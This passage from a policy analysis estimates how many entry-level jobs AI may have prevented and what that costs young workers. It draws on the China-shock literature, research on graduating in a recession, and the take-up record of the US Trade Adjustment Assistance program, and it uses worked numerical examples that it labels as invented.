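2. Estimate the shortfall in young workers at the same employers over the same period, and divide it into fewer hires and more separations.
3. Compare the answers with the records where they overlap. A firm that claims to have left ten posts unfilled while its headcount rose by ten needs a follow-up call.
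4. Use the answers to divide the shortfall into dismissals, leavers not replaced and planned posts cancelled.
5. Keep whatever remains as a separate, unexplained figure.

Suppose wage records show that a group of firms employs 600 fewer young people than the comparison predicts. The firms report that, because of AI, they dismissed 40 young workers, did not replace 200 who left and cancelled 60 planned entry-level posts. The 260 forgone jobs they acknowledge are already part of the 600, so adding them would count them twice. Subtracting all 300 reported losses from the 600 leaves 300 unexplained. These could be posts that managers never planned because they had AI, posts they chose not to report, or losses due to interest rates and other causes.

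Adoption dates can help narrow down the 300. If the unexplained part grows soon after firms start using AI, but not at similar firms that start later, AI probably accounts for some of it. If it is just as large at firms that have never used AI, other causes are more likely, although some of those firms may have stopped recruiting because they expected to use AI soon.

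## From separate estimates to a national count

One firm's hiring decisions affect workers and employers elsewhere. Multiplying the estimated number of jobs missing at a typical firm that uses AI by the number of such firms therefore would not give the national total, even if the figure for each firm were exactly right.

### Why the losses at firms do not add up

When a large company stops recruiting junior programmers, some of the people it would have hired find other technical work or join smaller employers, as Raymond and Dillon point out. That makes the national loss smaller than the company's, but only if the new employer fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. An applicant who beats someone else to an existing vacancy has merely passed the loss on. (Employers may open some extra posts when good applicants become easier to find, but it is hard to know how many.)

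Firms that adopt AI may also take business from their rivals. Suppose an accountancy firm uses AI to cut its fees and wins clients from a competitor, which then leaves eight posts empty. Counting only the first firm's missing hires leaves out those eight and understates the national loss. If the competitor is in the comparison group, the estimate for the first firm is also too low, because the competitor's own cut in hiring makes the first firm's cut look smaller.

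Lower prices probably reduce the national loss. The accountancy firm's hiring already reflects its own extra sales, but not the effects on its customers. A shop that pays less for its accounts might hire another assistant, and households that pay less for one thing can buy more of something else. But people who miss out on a job have less to spend.

New kinds of work also reduce the loss. If a firm that adopts AI creates these jobs itself, its headcount includes them, but it doesn't include jobs at a separate company that, for example, tests AI systems for hospitals. Firms that never open probably increase the loss, since a founder who manages alone with AI tools hires nobody. This isn't certain, because AI also helps some people start businesses they could not otherwise have afforded, and some of those businesses will hire.

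Shocks that affect adopters and other firms alike are harder to deal with, because comparing the two groups cancels them out. Researchers want to remove the effect of a rise in interest rates this way, but not the effect of AI itself. As in the Danish study, a comparison misses cuts that other firms make because they expect AI to do the work soon. If AI leads adopters to cut junior hiring by 30% and other firms by 10%, the comparison shows a gap of only 20 percentage points. A comparison can also overstate the losses if AI raises spending across the economy and so raises hiring in both groups. The part of the slump in technical hiring that Copilot does not explain may include both kinds of effect.

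### Chinese imports and the plants that nobody built

Economists who studied Chinese imports had the same difficulty turning comparisons into national totals. US manufacturing employment fell by 18% between March 2001 and March 2007. Justin Pierce of the Federal Reserve and Peter Schott of Yale linked the fall to a vote in Congress in October 2000. Tariffs on Chinese goods already averaged only about 4%, but they would have jumped to about 37% if Congress had ended the low rates at an annual review. The vote made the low rates permanent, which made it safer to move production to China. Employment then fell most in the industries where tariffs could have risen most.

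A preliminary 2012 draft of Pierce and Schott's *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* divided the effect between lower job creation and higher job destruction (jobs lost at establishments that close or shrink). Lower job creation accounted for 22% of the effect after one year and 44% after six.

When they measured from 1997 instead of 2001, using a different set of Census data, the share was 54%. One explanation they offer is that a company considering a new plant has reason to hold back as soon as tougher competition looks likely, while one that already has a plant can keep it open until the competition arrives. Hosseini and Lichtinger similarly suggest that managers stopped recruiting juniors before they had adopted AI.

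Pierce and Schott also used this result to explain why earlier research had found little effect from trade. That research relied on reports of mass layoffs, in which few firms mentioned moving work abroad. Such reports leave out jobs that were never created because a plant was never built.

Other estimates attribute much less of the job loss to reduced job creation. Asquith, Goswami and colleagues (2017), in *U.S. Job Flows and the China Shock*, used a commercial database of US establishments. They measured each industry's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports relative to the size of the US market and, separately, by the tariff increase that Congress had ruled out. The table breaks down the lost manufacturing jobs.

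| Estimate | Lower job creation | Higher job destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce and Schott's 2012 draft, after one year | 22% | 78% |
| Pierce and Schott's 2012 draft, after six years | 44% | 56% |
| Asquith and colleagues, import growth, 1992–2007 | None | All |
| Asquith and colleagues, tariff threat, 1992–2007 | 17% | 83% |
| Asquith and colleagues, tariff threat, allowing for other differences between industries | 50% | 50% |

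In the last row, which adjusts for differences in broad sector, production methods and earlier trends, the fall in job creation is statistically significant and the rise in job destruction is not. Asquith and colleagues still conclude that closures accounted for most of the job losses, which fits most of their estimates. They note that another version of Pierce and Schott's working paper put the share of job destruction above 80%. A government that had wanted to compensate for jobs never created because of the trade vote could therefore have defended any share from a sixth to a half.

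Asquith and colleagues also compared the effect of Chinese imports with that of a general fall in demand for labour. In areas whose main industries were shrinking nationwide, jobs disappeared because fewer establishments opened or expanded, while closures became less common. AI's effect so far, with less hiring and few extra departures, looks more like this than like the effect of Chinese imports. The resemblance is only approximate, since hiring and job creation are different, but it means that researchers cannot tell from a drop in hiring alone whether AI or an ordinary slump caused it.

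### From industries and towns to the whole country

The estimate of Chinese imports' total effect on US jobs depended even more on the method. Asquith and colleagues made one set of estimates by comparing industries and another by comparing 722 local labour markets. The table gives the estimated change in US employment from 1992 to 2007, in millions of jobs.

| Method | Import growth | Tariff threat |
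|---|---|---|
| Comparing industries: manufacturing only | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Comparing industries: including their suppliers and customers | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Comparing areas: industries exposed to Chinese competition | −2.1 | −3.9 |
| Comparing areas: other industries that trade with other places | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Comparing areas: local services and other unexposed work | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| Comparing areas: total | +0.3 | −1.8 |

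One research team, using one database, estimated totals ranging from a loss of 2.8 million jobs to a small gain. Comparing industries shows which ones shrank but not where their workers went. Comparing areas also counts people who find work nearby. On the import measure, the areas facing the most Chinese competition gained about as many jobs in local services as they lost in the exposed industries.

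That gain in services came from large movements in both directions. New establishments added about 3.8 million jobs, while closures removed 2.5 million, probably because people who had lost factory jobs spent less at local businesses. Earlier researchers, who looked only at the net change, had found neither effect.

The question remains open even with better data. Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential Census Bureau records in *The China Shock Revisited*, and they warn that the commercial database differs from official sources in its record of firms opening and closing. They also find that gains in services offset the losses in manufacturing on average. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from establishments that stayed open but switched their main activity to something like research, management or wholesale. Some of those jobs survived and were just counted under a different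 industry. The same could happen with AI if a software company becomes mainly a consultancy.

Earlier studies by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and co-authors had found no such offset. Bloom and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each team classified industries, whether it measured imports against the size of the market or the number of workers, and whether it began its analysis in 2000. They do not think any of these choices is necessarily right or wrong.

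Comparing areas also misses anything that affects every area at once, such as cheaper goods. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture links between areas or general equilibrium effects, meaning the adjustment of prices, wages and spending across the whole economy.

Pierce and Schott became more cautious about their estimates. Their 2012 draft included what they called a coarse counterfactual, in which manufacturing would have had over 4 million more workers in 2007 without the policy change. The published version, *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016), gives a relative decline of about 14%, and a footnote explains that the method cannot show what share of the lost jobs the policy caused. The 19% shortfall for young workers in AI-exposed jobs is also a relative figure, so the same caution applies.

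### Producing a range

Given all this, a government that needs a national number should publish a range and show how it got there:

1. State the unit. Suppose AI eliminates a post for four years, and people in posts like it normally stay for two. That is one missing post, two missing hires and four missing years of work.
2. State the baseline and the period. One possibility is the number of posts missing in June 2026, compared with a United States in which no employer had adopted generative AI since November 2022.
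3. Estimate the loss at adopters, keep its margin of error, and say which kinds of firm the evidence covers.
4. Choose a low and a high value for each of the gaps described above, such as re-employment and business taken from rivals. Say which values come from evidence and which are guesses.
5. For the lower bound, combine the smallest losses with the largest offsets. For the upper bound, do the reverse. The lower bound may be negative, which would mean that AI created more jobs than it prevented.
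6. Check the result against national data. An upper bound of 5 million missing white-collar jobs, for example, would need a good explanation when the whole gap from the pre-pandemic trend is 1.5 million.

The re-employment share can affect the result more than anything else in this procedure. Suppose a group of firms that use AI makes 100 fewer hires in a year than they would have made without AI. Their rivals make 15 fewer hires because they lose customers, and employers elsewhere make 10 more because AI has made something they buy cheaper. The net loss is 105 hires, minus the number of people among the original 100 who fill posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. The last column assumes that the country has 2,000 such groups of firms.

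| Share of the 100 who fill posts that would otherwise have stayed empty | National loss per 100 missing hires at adopters | National total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105 | 210,000 |
| 20% | 85 | 170,000 |
| 50% | 55 | 110,000 |
| 80% | 25 | 50,000 |

If the evidence shows only that the share is between 20% and 80%, the estimate ranges from 50,000 to 170,000, even if every other number is known exactly.

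A survey of the 100 people could mislead on its own. Suppose it found 80 of them in work a year later, which would seem to match the bottom row. If 40 of the 80 had beaten other applicants who then found nothing, only the other 40 filled posts that would have stayed empty, so the loss would be 65 for every 100 missing hires, or 130,000 nationally. Researchers would also have to study the employers and the unsuccessful applicants to find this out.

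### AI's effect on monthly job growth

SIEPR concludes that AI's effect on total US employment is probably small so far, but it does not estimate the effect in jobs per month. It cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms report any effect on their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Because these figures count firms rather than jobs, the net loss could still be large if the firms reporting cuts were bigger than those reporting gains.

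Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues collected forecasts from executives in four countries, who on average expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years. US private employers have about 135 million workers, so a reduction matching that average would be about 945,000 jobs, or roughly 26,000 a month. Counting only the firms that expect cuts, the reduction is 1.05%, or about 39,000 jobs a month.

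This calculation assumes that American firms resemble the four-country average, that the cuts arrive evenly, and that executives can separate AI's effect on their staffing from other causes. It also leaves out firms that open or fail to open during the three years.

US employment grew by about 200,000 in October 2026, so a loss of 26,000 jobs a month would matter. But it would be hard to see in the national figures, because it equals only about half a percent of the 5.4 million hires that month.

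### Could new work make up for the loss?

Earlier technologies eliminated some occupations and created others, and total employment rose, as SIEPR notes. This history supports the optimists, and research on trade offers them some support too. *Job Creation, Job Destruction, and International Competition*, a literature review from the Boston Fed, concludes that in the long run international factors move jobs between and within industries but leave total employment largely unchanged.

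*Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) considers a scenario in which half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear over five years, which would be about 2.6 million a year. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for embracing automation, regards this as manageable. American employers lay off or fire about 20 million people in a normal year, so ITIF equates the annual loss to about six weeks of ordinary turnover.

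That comparison is misleading because most people who lose jobs in a normal year can find new ones with other employers that are hiring, whereas in this scenario the hiring disappears. A loss of 2.6 million jobs a year is about 217,000 a month, slightly more than US employment growth in October 2026. Unless new work appeared at the same pace, employment would stop growing.

ITIF expects new work to appear, partly because graduates without jobs would still spend money from their families, savings or the government, and companies would hire people to serve them. This argument is weak because the families would probably have spent much of that money anyway, and the graduates would have spent more if they had wages. ITIF makes a better argument that automation raises productivity, which lowers prices or raises wages, and people spend the extra money on things other people make.

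To show that this is already happening, optimists would need evidence that AI caused the new jobs. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that bought business AI tools grew by 10% in the two years after adoption, mostly at the firms that spent the most per employee. But the companies that bought Copilot were already growing faster than others before it existed, so growth after adoption is weak evidence that AI caused it. The new jobs would also have to add to national employment, rather than replace jobs at rivals that lost business to adopters.

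Even if new work replaced every missing job, that work might go to other people. Bloom and colleagues find that in places with many graduates, including much of the West Coast, gains in services clearly exceeded the losses in manufacturing. In places with few graduates and many factories, including much of the South and the Midwest, the gains barely covered the losses. Nearly all the new service jobs were at establishments that paid well for their industry, and about three quarters were at firms with more than 1,000 employees.

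AI could lead to more jobs for experienced workers and fewer for new ones, rather than more jobs in some places and fewer in others, so many graduates could be without a first job even if the national count of forgone jobs were zero.

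## Valuing the loss to people who were not hired

Most people who miss out on an entry-level job eventually find other work, but they lose some months of pay, earn less for as long as they work in a worse job, and miss some of what the first job would have taught them. Nobody has yet measured this loss for people whom AI kept out of a first job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) notes that there is not yet evidence on where young workers go next. The best substitute is research on scarring, a lasting loss of earnings or employment from a bad start, among people who left school or college in a recession.

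### Starting work in a recession

These studies compare people who entered work when and where unemployment was high with similar people who entered when and where it was low. In simplified form, they estimate

earnings = usual earnings at that stage of a career + effect × unemployment rate at entry

with adjustments for the state and the calendar year. The effect can differ for each year since entry, which shows how long the damage lasts. People might delay graduating to avoid a slump, so researchers often check their results with the unemployment rate in the year when each person would normally have finished.

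Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, studied more than 500 white men who graduated from US colleges between 1979 and 1989, following them for 14 to 23 years (strategy+business, *When It Pays to Stay in School*). Each extra percentage point of national unemployment lowered their wages by 6% to 8% in the first year and by 2.5% after fifteen years (Yale Alumni Magazine, *When the bad times roll*). Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, used a much larger dataset of tax and employer records for men who left Canadian universities between 1976 and 1995. Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, used household surveys to study people who entered the US labour market from 1976 to 2015, including women and people without degrees.

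| Study | First-year loss per point of unemployment | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | 6% to 8% | Not within the period studied |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | 1.8% | About ten years |
| Schwandt and von Wachter | 3.8% | About ten years |

The Canadian figure is lower partly because it uses youth unemployment, which rises more in a recession than the overall rate. If unemployment rose by five points, Kahn's estimate would imply a first-year loss of 30% or more, well above what the larger studies find. Her sample was small and centred on the deep recession of the early 1980s, so the other two estimates are safer to use.

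In the Canadian study, a five-point rise in the unemployment rate cost graduates about 9% of their earnings in the first year, 4% after five years and nothing after ten. Few were out of work for long, and most of the loss came from lower pay because they started at smaller firms that paid less. They caught up by changing employers during the first five years or so, and after that mostly by advancing within a firm.

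The fifth of graduates with the lowest expected earnings, based on their university and subject, lost about 15% of earnings in the first year and were still 7.5% behind after ten years, while the top fifth had almost recovered after four.

von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, puts a price on a five-point rise in US unemployment. Over ten years it costs college graduates 5% of their earnings, people who stopped at high school 11%, and people who did not finish high school 13%. Non-white entrants lose 11% and white entrants 10%. In dollars the loss is similar at every level of education, between $21,000 and $26,000 in 2019 prices, because graduates lose a smaller share of a larger amount.

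These sums leave out harm later in life. The earnings gap reopens in middle age, and from their late thirties, people who started work in a slump die at higher rates than those who started in better times. Estimates based on past recessions may also understate the loss today. *Cashier or Consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer) found that the Great Recession of 2007–09 reduced graduates' early earnings by much more than would be expected from earlier recessions.

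### Why AI may do different damage

After a recession, better employers start hiring again, and unlucky graduates move to them. Kahn argued that graduates might do better to wait out a slump in graduate school, which makes sense only if the jobs come back. If they don't, the loss could last much longer. Large Japanese employers recruit most graduates at fairs held at the end of university, and people who miss out cannot return the following year. Von Wachter cites research showing that these people go through a long period of unstable and part-time work. AI could have a similar effect if it permanently removed the usual way into an occupation.

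The forgone job might not have lasted. A junior programmer hired in 2024 could lose the job to a better AI system in 2028, in which case someone who was never hired has lost four years in that job rather than a whole career.

The loss also depends on whether other occupations are doing well. In the early twentieth century, US telephone companies replaced operators with automatic dialling, one city at a time. According to a brief from the Cato Institute, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, a loss of about 2% of all jobs for that group. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) finds that later cohorts of young women were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew. Existing operators were hurt most, and a decade later they were more likely to have a lower-paying occupation or no job.

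With AI, entrants have borne most of the loss instead. The telephone case shows that entrants can switch to other work when there is enough of it. This is only partly reassuring, because the clerical jobs that many of those young women took are now among the most exposed to AI.

AI may also hurt different graduates than recessions do. Graduates with the best prospects recover fastest from a recession because they move to large, well-paying firms. But large firms were quicker to buy Copilot, and in the contract-review study it was large firms that cut junior hiring. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are now joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

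### What 120 missing posts would cost

Suppose 1,000 people leave education in the same year hoping to work in exposed occupations, and employers create 120 fewer entry-level jobs in those occupations than they otherwise would have. Each missing job leaves one person without a comparable one. All the figures are invented, but their rough size is based on the recession studies.

With the post, the person would earn $50,000 in the first year and $5,000 more each year after that. Their pay would nearly double over ten years, which is typical. Without the post, they spend a year on casual work that pays $20,000 and then find a job that pays 16% less than the post would have paid by then. The gap narrows by two percentage points a year.

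A dollar lost in ten years is worth less than a dollar lost now, because a smaller sum invested today could grow to replace it. The last column therefore reduces later losses by 5% a year, the rate von Wachter uses.

| Year | Earnings with the post | Earnings without it | Loss | Loss, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $55,000 | $46,200 | $8,800 | $8,381 |
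| 3 | $60,000 | $51,600 | $8,400 | $7,619 |
| 4 | $65,000 | $57,200 | $7,800 | $6,738 |
| 5 | $70,000 | $63,000 | $7,000 | $5,759 |
| 6 | $75,000 | $69,000 | $6,000 | $4,701 |
| 7 | $80,000 | $75,200 | $4,800 | $3,582 |
| 8 | $85,000 | $81,600 | $3,400 | $2,416 |
| 9 | $90,000 | $88,200 | $1,800 | $1,218 |
| 10 | $95,000 | $95,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $78,000 | $70,414 |

Each missing job costs about $70,400. For 120 jobs the total is $8.45 million, or $8,450 for each of the 1,000 entrants. In the first year the cohort earns 7.2% less than it would have, which is close to the 9% that Canadian graduates lose in a typical recession.

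The total depends mainly on what happens after the first year:

| Assumption | Loss per missing job | Loss per cohort member |
|---|---|---|
| Person finds an equally good job after three months without pay | $12,500 | $1,500 |
| One-year delay, then the gap closes by year ten | $70,400 | $8,450 |
| One-year delay, then pay stays 16% lower through year ten | $113,500 | $13,600 |

The top row resembles the telephone case, and the bottom row resembles the Japanese one. Researchers have no good way to choose between them until they can follow the people affected for several years. A government that published only the middle figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

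Lost earnings also differ from lost welfare, since people who earn less pay less tax, may receive benefits and may have more free time. One study that von Wachter cites examined how much pay soldiers would give up to avoid leaving the military during a recession, and its results imply that people bear a little over two thirds of the lost earnings themselves. On that basis, a payment of $47,000 would roughly make up for a $70,400 loss. The public bears the rest, along with any extra costs of crime and ill health.

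### Training that juniors pay for with their work

An entry-level job also teaches skills, and later employers get part of the value of those skills. Firms are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker after training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that entry-level work can cover the cost of training. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so it recovers that cost before the lawyer can leave. His co-author Luis Rayo describes the same bargain in Kellogg Insight (2026). In exchange for training, the master pays the apprentice less than they produce for a while.

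If AI can review contracts, juniors have less to offer in exchange for training. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo find that the effect on careers depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), careers remain at least as profitable as before. Below that, the training period shrinks, and further advances in AI could make whole careers unviable.

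Suppose a fully trained accountant produces $300,000 of work a year, and a novice who can just outperform AI produces $100,000. The ratio of expert to novice output is 3, so the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice must produce $150,000 to outperform it, and the expert's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. AI might also raise the expert's output, which would push the ratio back up.

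Ide points out that most juniors cannot pay for training with money instead, because they have no savings, wages cannot fall below zero, and no bank can repossess expertise if a borrower defaults. The best experts therefore take on fewer juniors than would be worthwhile for the economy. In Ide's model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because more juniors learn from less skilled experts. A count of forgone jobs would miss this loss. The effect reverses if AI lets each top expert run more projects and so train more juniors, but Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better.

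The table already includes part of the training loss, because people with fewer skills earn less. Only the part that employers would have kept is extra. Suppose employers pay workers 80 cents of every additional dollar that their skills produce. Then each dollar of pay lost through missing skills costs future employers another 25 cents. The discounted pay loss after the first year is $40,400, so employers lose up to $10,100 per missing job. The true figure is probably lower, because Oreopoulos and colleagues attribute up to half of the lasting loss to worse employers, and a worker at a worse employer may be just as skilled.

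### Evidence from software careers

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software, where firms hire fewer juniors and the juniors they hire may learn less because AI does much of the work they would have practiced on. The effects take years to appear, since a junior who learns poorly in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until sometime between 2030 and 2035.

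*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) reports interviews with eight South Koreans about to enter software engineering and six senior engineers about how AI may weaken junior training. They say senior engineers now give AI the minor bug fixes and routine coding that juniors used to learn from. Students rely on AI too, so they arrive with less practice in solving problems on their own. Yu and Moon recruited all 14 through their own networks, so the interviews can show how training might erode but not how often it does.

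*From Junior to Senior* (2026), another study of software engineers, is more hopeful. The juniors it studied limited their own use of AI in order to learn, and it argues that seniors should spend less time answering coding questions and more time asking questions that develop juniors' judgement. That might work, but nobody has yet compared the long-term careers of people trained this way with those of people trained the old way.

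Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, cites Matt Beane's finding that surgical robots reduced trainee surgeons' operating time years before ChatGPT. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, doubts that AI caused most of the fall in entry-level hiring, but he thinks firms have stopped funding the process that produces experienced staff.

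### The claimant problem

All 1,000 people in the example risked missing out on a job, but nobody can show which 120 would have been hired. The recession studies cannot identify them because they measure averages. A graduate who earns little might have missed out on a job because of AI, or might have struggled in any year.

A government could pay everyone an equal share, $8,450 each. No one would have to prove anything, and no one would gain by staying out of work. But 88% of the money would go to people who would have found jobs anyway, while the 120 who lost $70,400 would get back only 12% of it. (Some of the other 880 may have lost a little too, if more applicants competing for fewer posts pushed down starting pay.)

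Alternatively, it could pay only those who fare badly, such as people who earn less than $25,000 in their first year. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 would have fallen below that line without AI, and 200 do with AI. The same budget would give each of the 200 people $42,250. The 120 people AI pushed below the line would then recover 60% of their loss, but 40% of the money would go to the other 80, whom AI did not harm. A graduate who quickly took a permanent job at $35,000 would get nothing, despite losing $15,000 a year, and people near the line would have a reason to earn less.

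There is a good case for helping the other 80 too, since they need the money just as much. But a scheme that covers them is ordinary social insurance, and there is little reason to estimate how many jobs AI prevented before setting it up. Such a scheme would fill a gap, because unemployment insurance excludes most new entrants to the labor market.

The third possibility is to pay none of the 1,000 and spend the money on restoring entry-level jobs. Employers then choose whom to hire, so the government does not need to know who would have been hired without AI. This is also the only one of these approaches that replaces lost training.

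A hiring subsidy is worthwhile only if it creates enough additional jobs. Suppose it costs $15,000 per hire. If one hire in four is an additional job, each additional job costs $60,000, less than the $70,400 loss it prevents. If only one in five is additional, the cost rises to $75,000, which is worthwhile only if the training loss to future employers is also counted. This assumes that a restored job prevents the whole loss, which is more likely for people leaving education now than for those who missed out two years ago, because employers may prefer newer graduates.

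## Whom trade adjustment programs reached

Since 1962 the United States has had Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. It pays for retraining, supports people's incomes while they train, and offers a few smaller benefits. It is a useful precedent for AI because it compensates people only for harm from one economic force. Its applicants could each name an employer and the date their job ended, which people who were never hired cannot do. Even so, only about half of the workers the government had found eligible took up the program's main benefits.

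Before a worker could be paid, someone had to petition on behalf of a group of workers, and the Department of Labor had to certify that trade had contributed to their job losses. The state then had to find and notify each worker, who had to enrol in training by a deadline or get a waiver. Most of the evidence on how many workers made it through this process comes from an evaluation of the program's 2002 rules, which the department commissioned, and from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

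### Certifying a group of workers

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) describes the rules in force from 2015 to mid-2021. Workers, their union, their employer or a state official could file a two-page petition. The workers covered had to have lost their jobs, had their hours and wages cut to less than 80% of normal, or faced the threat of either.

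Trade also had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The law defines this as being an important cause, but not necessarily more important than any other, so workers could qualify even if weak demand would have closed their plant anyway. Petitioners could show that the firm's sales or output had fallen while competing imports rose, or that the firm had moved the work abroad. Workers at a certified firm's suppliers could also qualify, for example if the firm bought at least 20% of the supplier's output.

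Nobody knows how many workers lost jobs to trade without anyone filing a petition for them. According to Public Citizen's *How to Interpret the Trade Adjustment Assistance Data*, qualifying was so difficult that some unions sent their members to other programs instead. GAO came closest to measuring the gap when it looked at what would happen if the government certified whole industries instead of individual workplaces. In 69 industries that already had several certified petitions, the number of eligible workers could more than double. With stricter criteria, such as a proven rise in imports' market share over three years, it would grow by less than 10%. The larger figure includes people who lost their jobs for reasons other than trade, so it probably overstates how many the petition system missed.

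GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) reports that the department approved about two thirds of the petitions it investigated in fiscal years 2004 to 2006, covering an estimated 400,000 workers. Decisions took 32 days on average, according to GAO testimony from the same year. About 40% of denials were because the workers did not make a physical product. Until Congress opened the program to service workers in 2009, a call-centre employee whose job moved overseas would normally have been denied for this reason.

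The approval rate has varied widely. The department denied about 60% of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85% in 1981, according to GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982). GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1992) found flaws in the investigations of 63% of petitions filed in 1990 and 1991. As a result, the department denied help to some eligible workers and gave it to some ineligible ones.

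The department could separate trade from other causes even within one layoff. When the Toro Company closed an engine plant in Mississippi, more than 100 people lost their jobs, but the department attributed only 40 of those losses to trade.

### Finding and telling each worker

A certification covered workers the firm laid off from as early as one year before the petition until two years after approval. The state asked the employer for their names and addresses, then wrote to each one. It also held meetings, often at the workplace, to explain the benefits.

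In *National Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, Dolfin and Berk (2010) analysed a telephone survey of 2,860 eligible workers in 26 states. The government had certified their groups between November 2005 and October 2006. The survey defined participants as people who had received at least one of the program's main benefits: income support, training, help with health insurance, or a wage supplement for older workers.

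| Share of eligible workers | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered a letter from the state | 80% | 57% |
| Attended an orientation or met program staff | 79% | 45% |
| Had heard of the program by the time of the survey | 99% | 81% |
| Knew that it paid for training | 90% | 60% |

Since participants made up half of the eligible workers, about 90% of the whole group had heard of the program, though fewer knew what it offered. The gap between the columns doesn't prove that letters caused people to enrol, because people who enrolled have more reason to remember a letter. The interviews took place an average of 28 months after people first claimed unemployment benefits.

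Late certification made workers harder to notify. More than half had lost their jobs before the government certified their group, and about one in seven had lost them more than six months earlier. Some would have moved on by the time the state could tell them they qualified.

Overall take-up of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was 50%, but it was no more than 30% in some states and over 80% in others (Berk and Schochet 2012, *Impact Estimates Regarding Nonparticipants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*). Some states sent reminders, telephoned people who had not replied, or translated their letters. But take-up also depended on how easily people could find work without help, and most of the variation remained unexplained in the evaluation.

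### Deadlines, training and payment

Under the 2002 rules, workers who wanted income support had to enter training within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of losing their job, whichever was later. Suppose a worker lost her job on 1 March and the government certified her group on 1 May. Her deadline would be 26 June, eight weeks after certification, because the 16 weeks from her job loss would end earlier, on 21 June. In those eight weeks, the state would have to get her name from her former employer, write to her and arrange an interview, and she would have to choose a course that might last two years. Nearly three quarters of states told GAO that getting workers enrolled in time was a problem. Congress later extended the limit to 26 weeks.

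States could waive the training requirement, for example if a worker was in poor health or already had skills that employers wanted. Some states began issuing waivers to nearly everyone who attended a meeting, to protect the workers' right to benefits. This distorted the official statistics, because in some states at least half of the recorded participants had received only a waiver, while other states did not record such people at all. Berk and Schochet therefore exclude people who received only a waiver from their 50% take-up rate.

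To receive income support, workers also needed at least 26 weeks of work at the affected firm in the 52 weeks before the layoff, and had to be entitled to state unemployment benefits. The program's weekly payments began when those benefits ran out and equalled the worker's last unemployment benefit.

Almost all participants (98%) received income support, but only 60% started training within a year of becoming eligible. Among participants aged 50 or over, 57% knew about the wage supplement, which paid half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Only 13% of those who knew about it applied, and 54% of applicants received it, which implies that about 4% of participants in this age group did. The most common reason for not applying was that people had not found a job, and 11% had missed the deadline.

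Take-up varied between workplaces. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2006) followed about 1,500 workers after five plant closures. At each plant, 72% to 100% of the workers visited a public job centre, but only 9% to 39% started training. At a Weyerhaeuser paper mill in Washington State, more than half of the workforce was 55 or older. Almost 60% of these older workers retired, and only 5% trained.

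### Why half of the eligible workers stayed out

The survey asked non-participants why they had not applied, and let them give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of non-participants |
|---|---|
| Found a job | 36% |
| Did not know about the program | 14% |
| Did not know how to apply | 12% |
| Not interested in training | 10% |
| Did not think they were eligible | 10% |
| Did not think they would benefit | 6% |
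| Former employer took them back | 3% |
| Too old, or retiring | 3% |
| Found the rules too complicated | 3% |

About 38% of those who did not take part cited a lack of information, slightly more than the share who had found a job. States generally sent letters, so some of these people had probably received one and forgotten or misunderstood it. Graduates were less likely to take part than people with less education (36%, compared with about 50%). People who expected their old employer to recall them were also less likely to take part.

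Berk and Schochet also asked whether non-participants had gained anything from being eligible. They compared the non-participants with unemployed manufacturing workers from the same areas who had lost their jobs at the same time but were not eligible. The two groups had similar work histories and personal characteristics.

| Over the two years after job loss | Eligible non-participants | Comparison workers |
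|---|---|---|
| Received some help with finding work | 74% | 66% |
| Enrolled in training | 18% | 18% |
| Employed at the end of two years | About 75% | About 75% |
| Average earnings in the last three months | $5,536 | $5,100 |

The difference in earnings could easily be due to chance. Eligibility brought these workers a little more advice, but the study found no evidence that it led to better jobs. Random assignment was impossible because the law entitled every eligible worker to help, so unmeasured differences between the groups could have hidden a small effect.

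Workers who stayed out of the program could still be harmed by losing their jobs. According to Dolfin and Berk, non-participants earned about $20,300 on average in the second year after job loss, compared with about $31,300 in the year before the loss. The two reports define non-participants slightly differently, so the fall of about a third is approximate. Someone who quickly took a worse job would count as having "found a job" but could still have lost a lot of money.

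### From 1,000 lost jobs to 201 recipients

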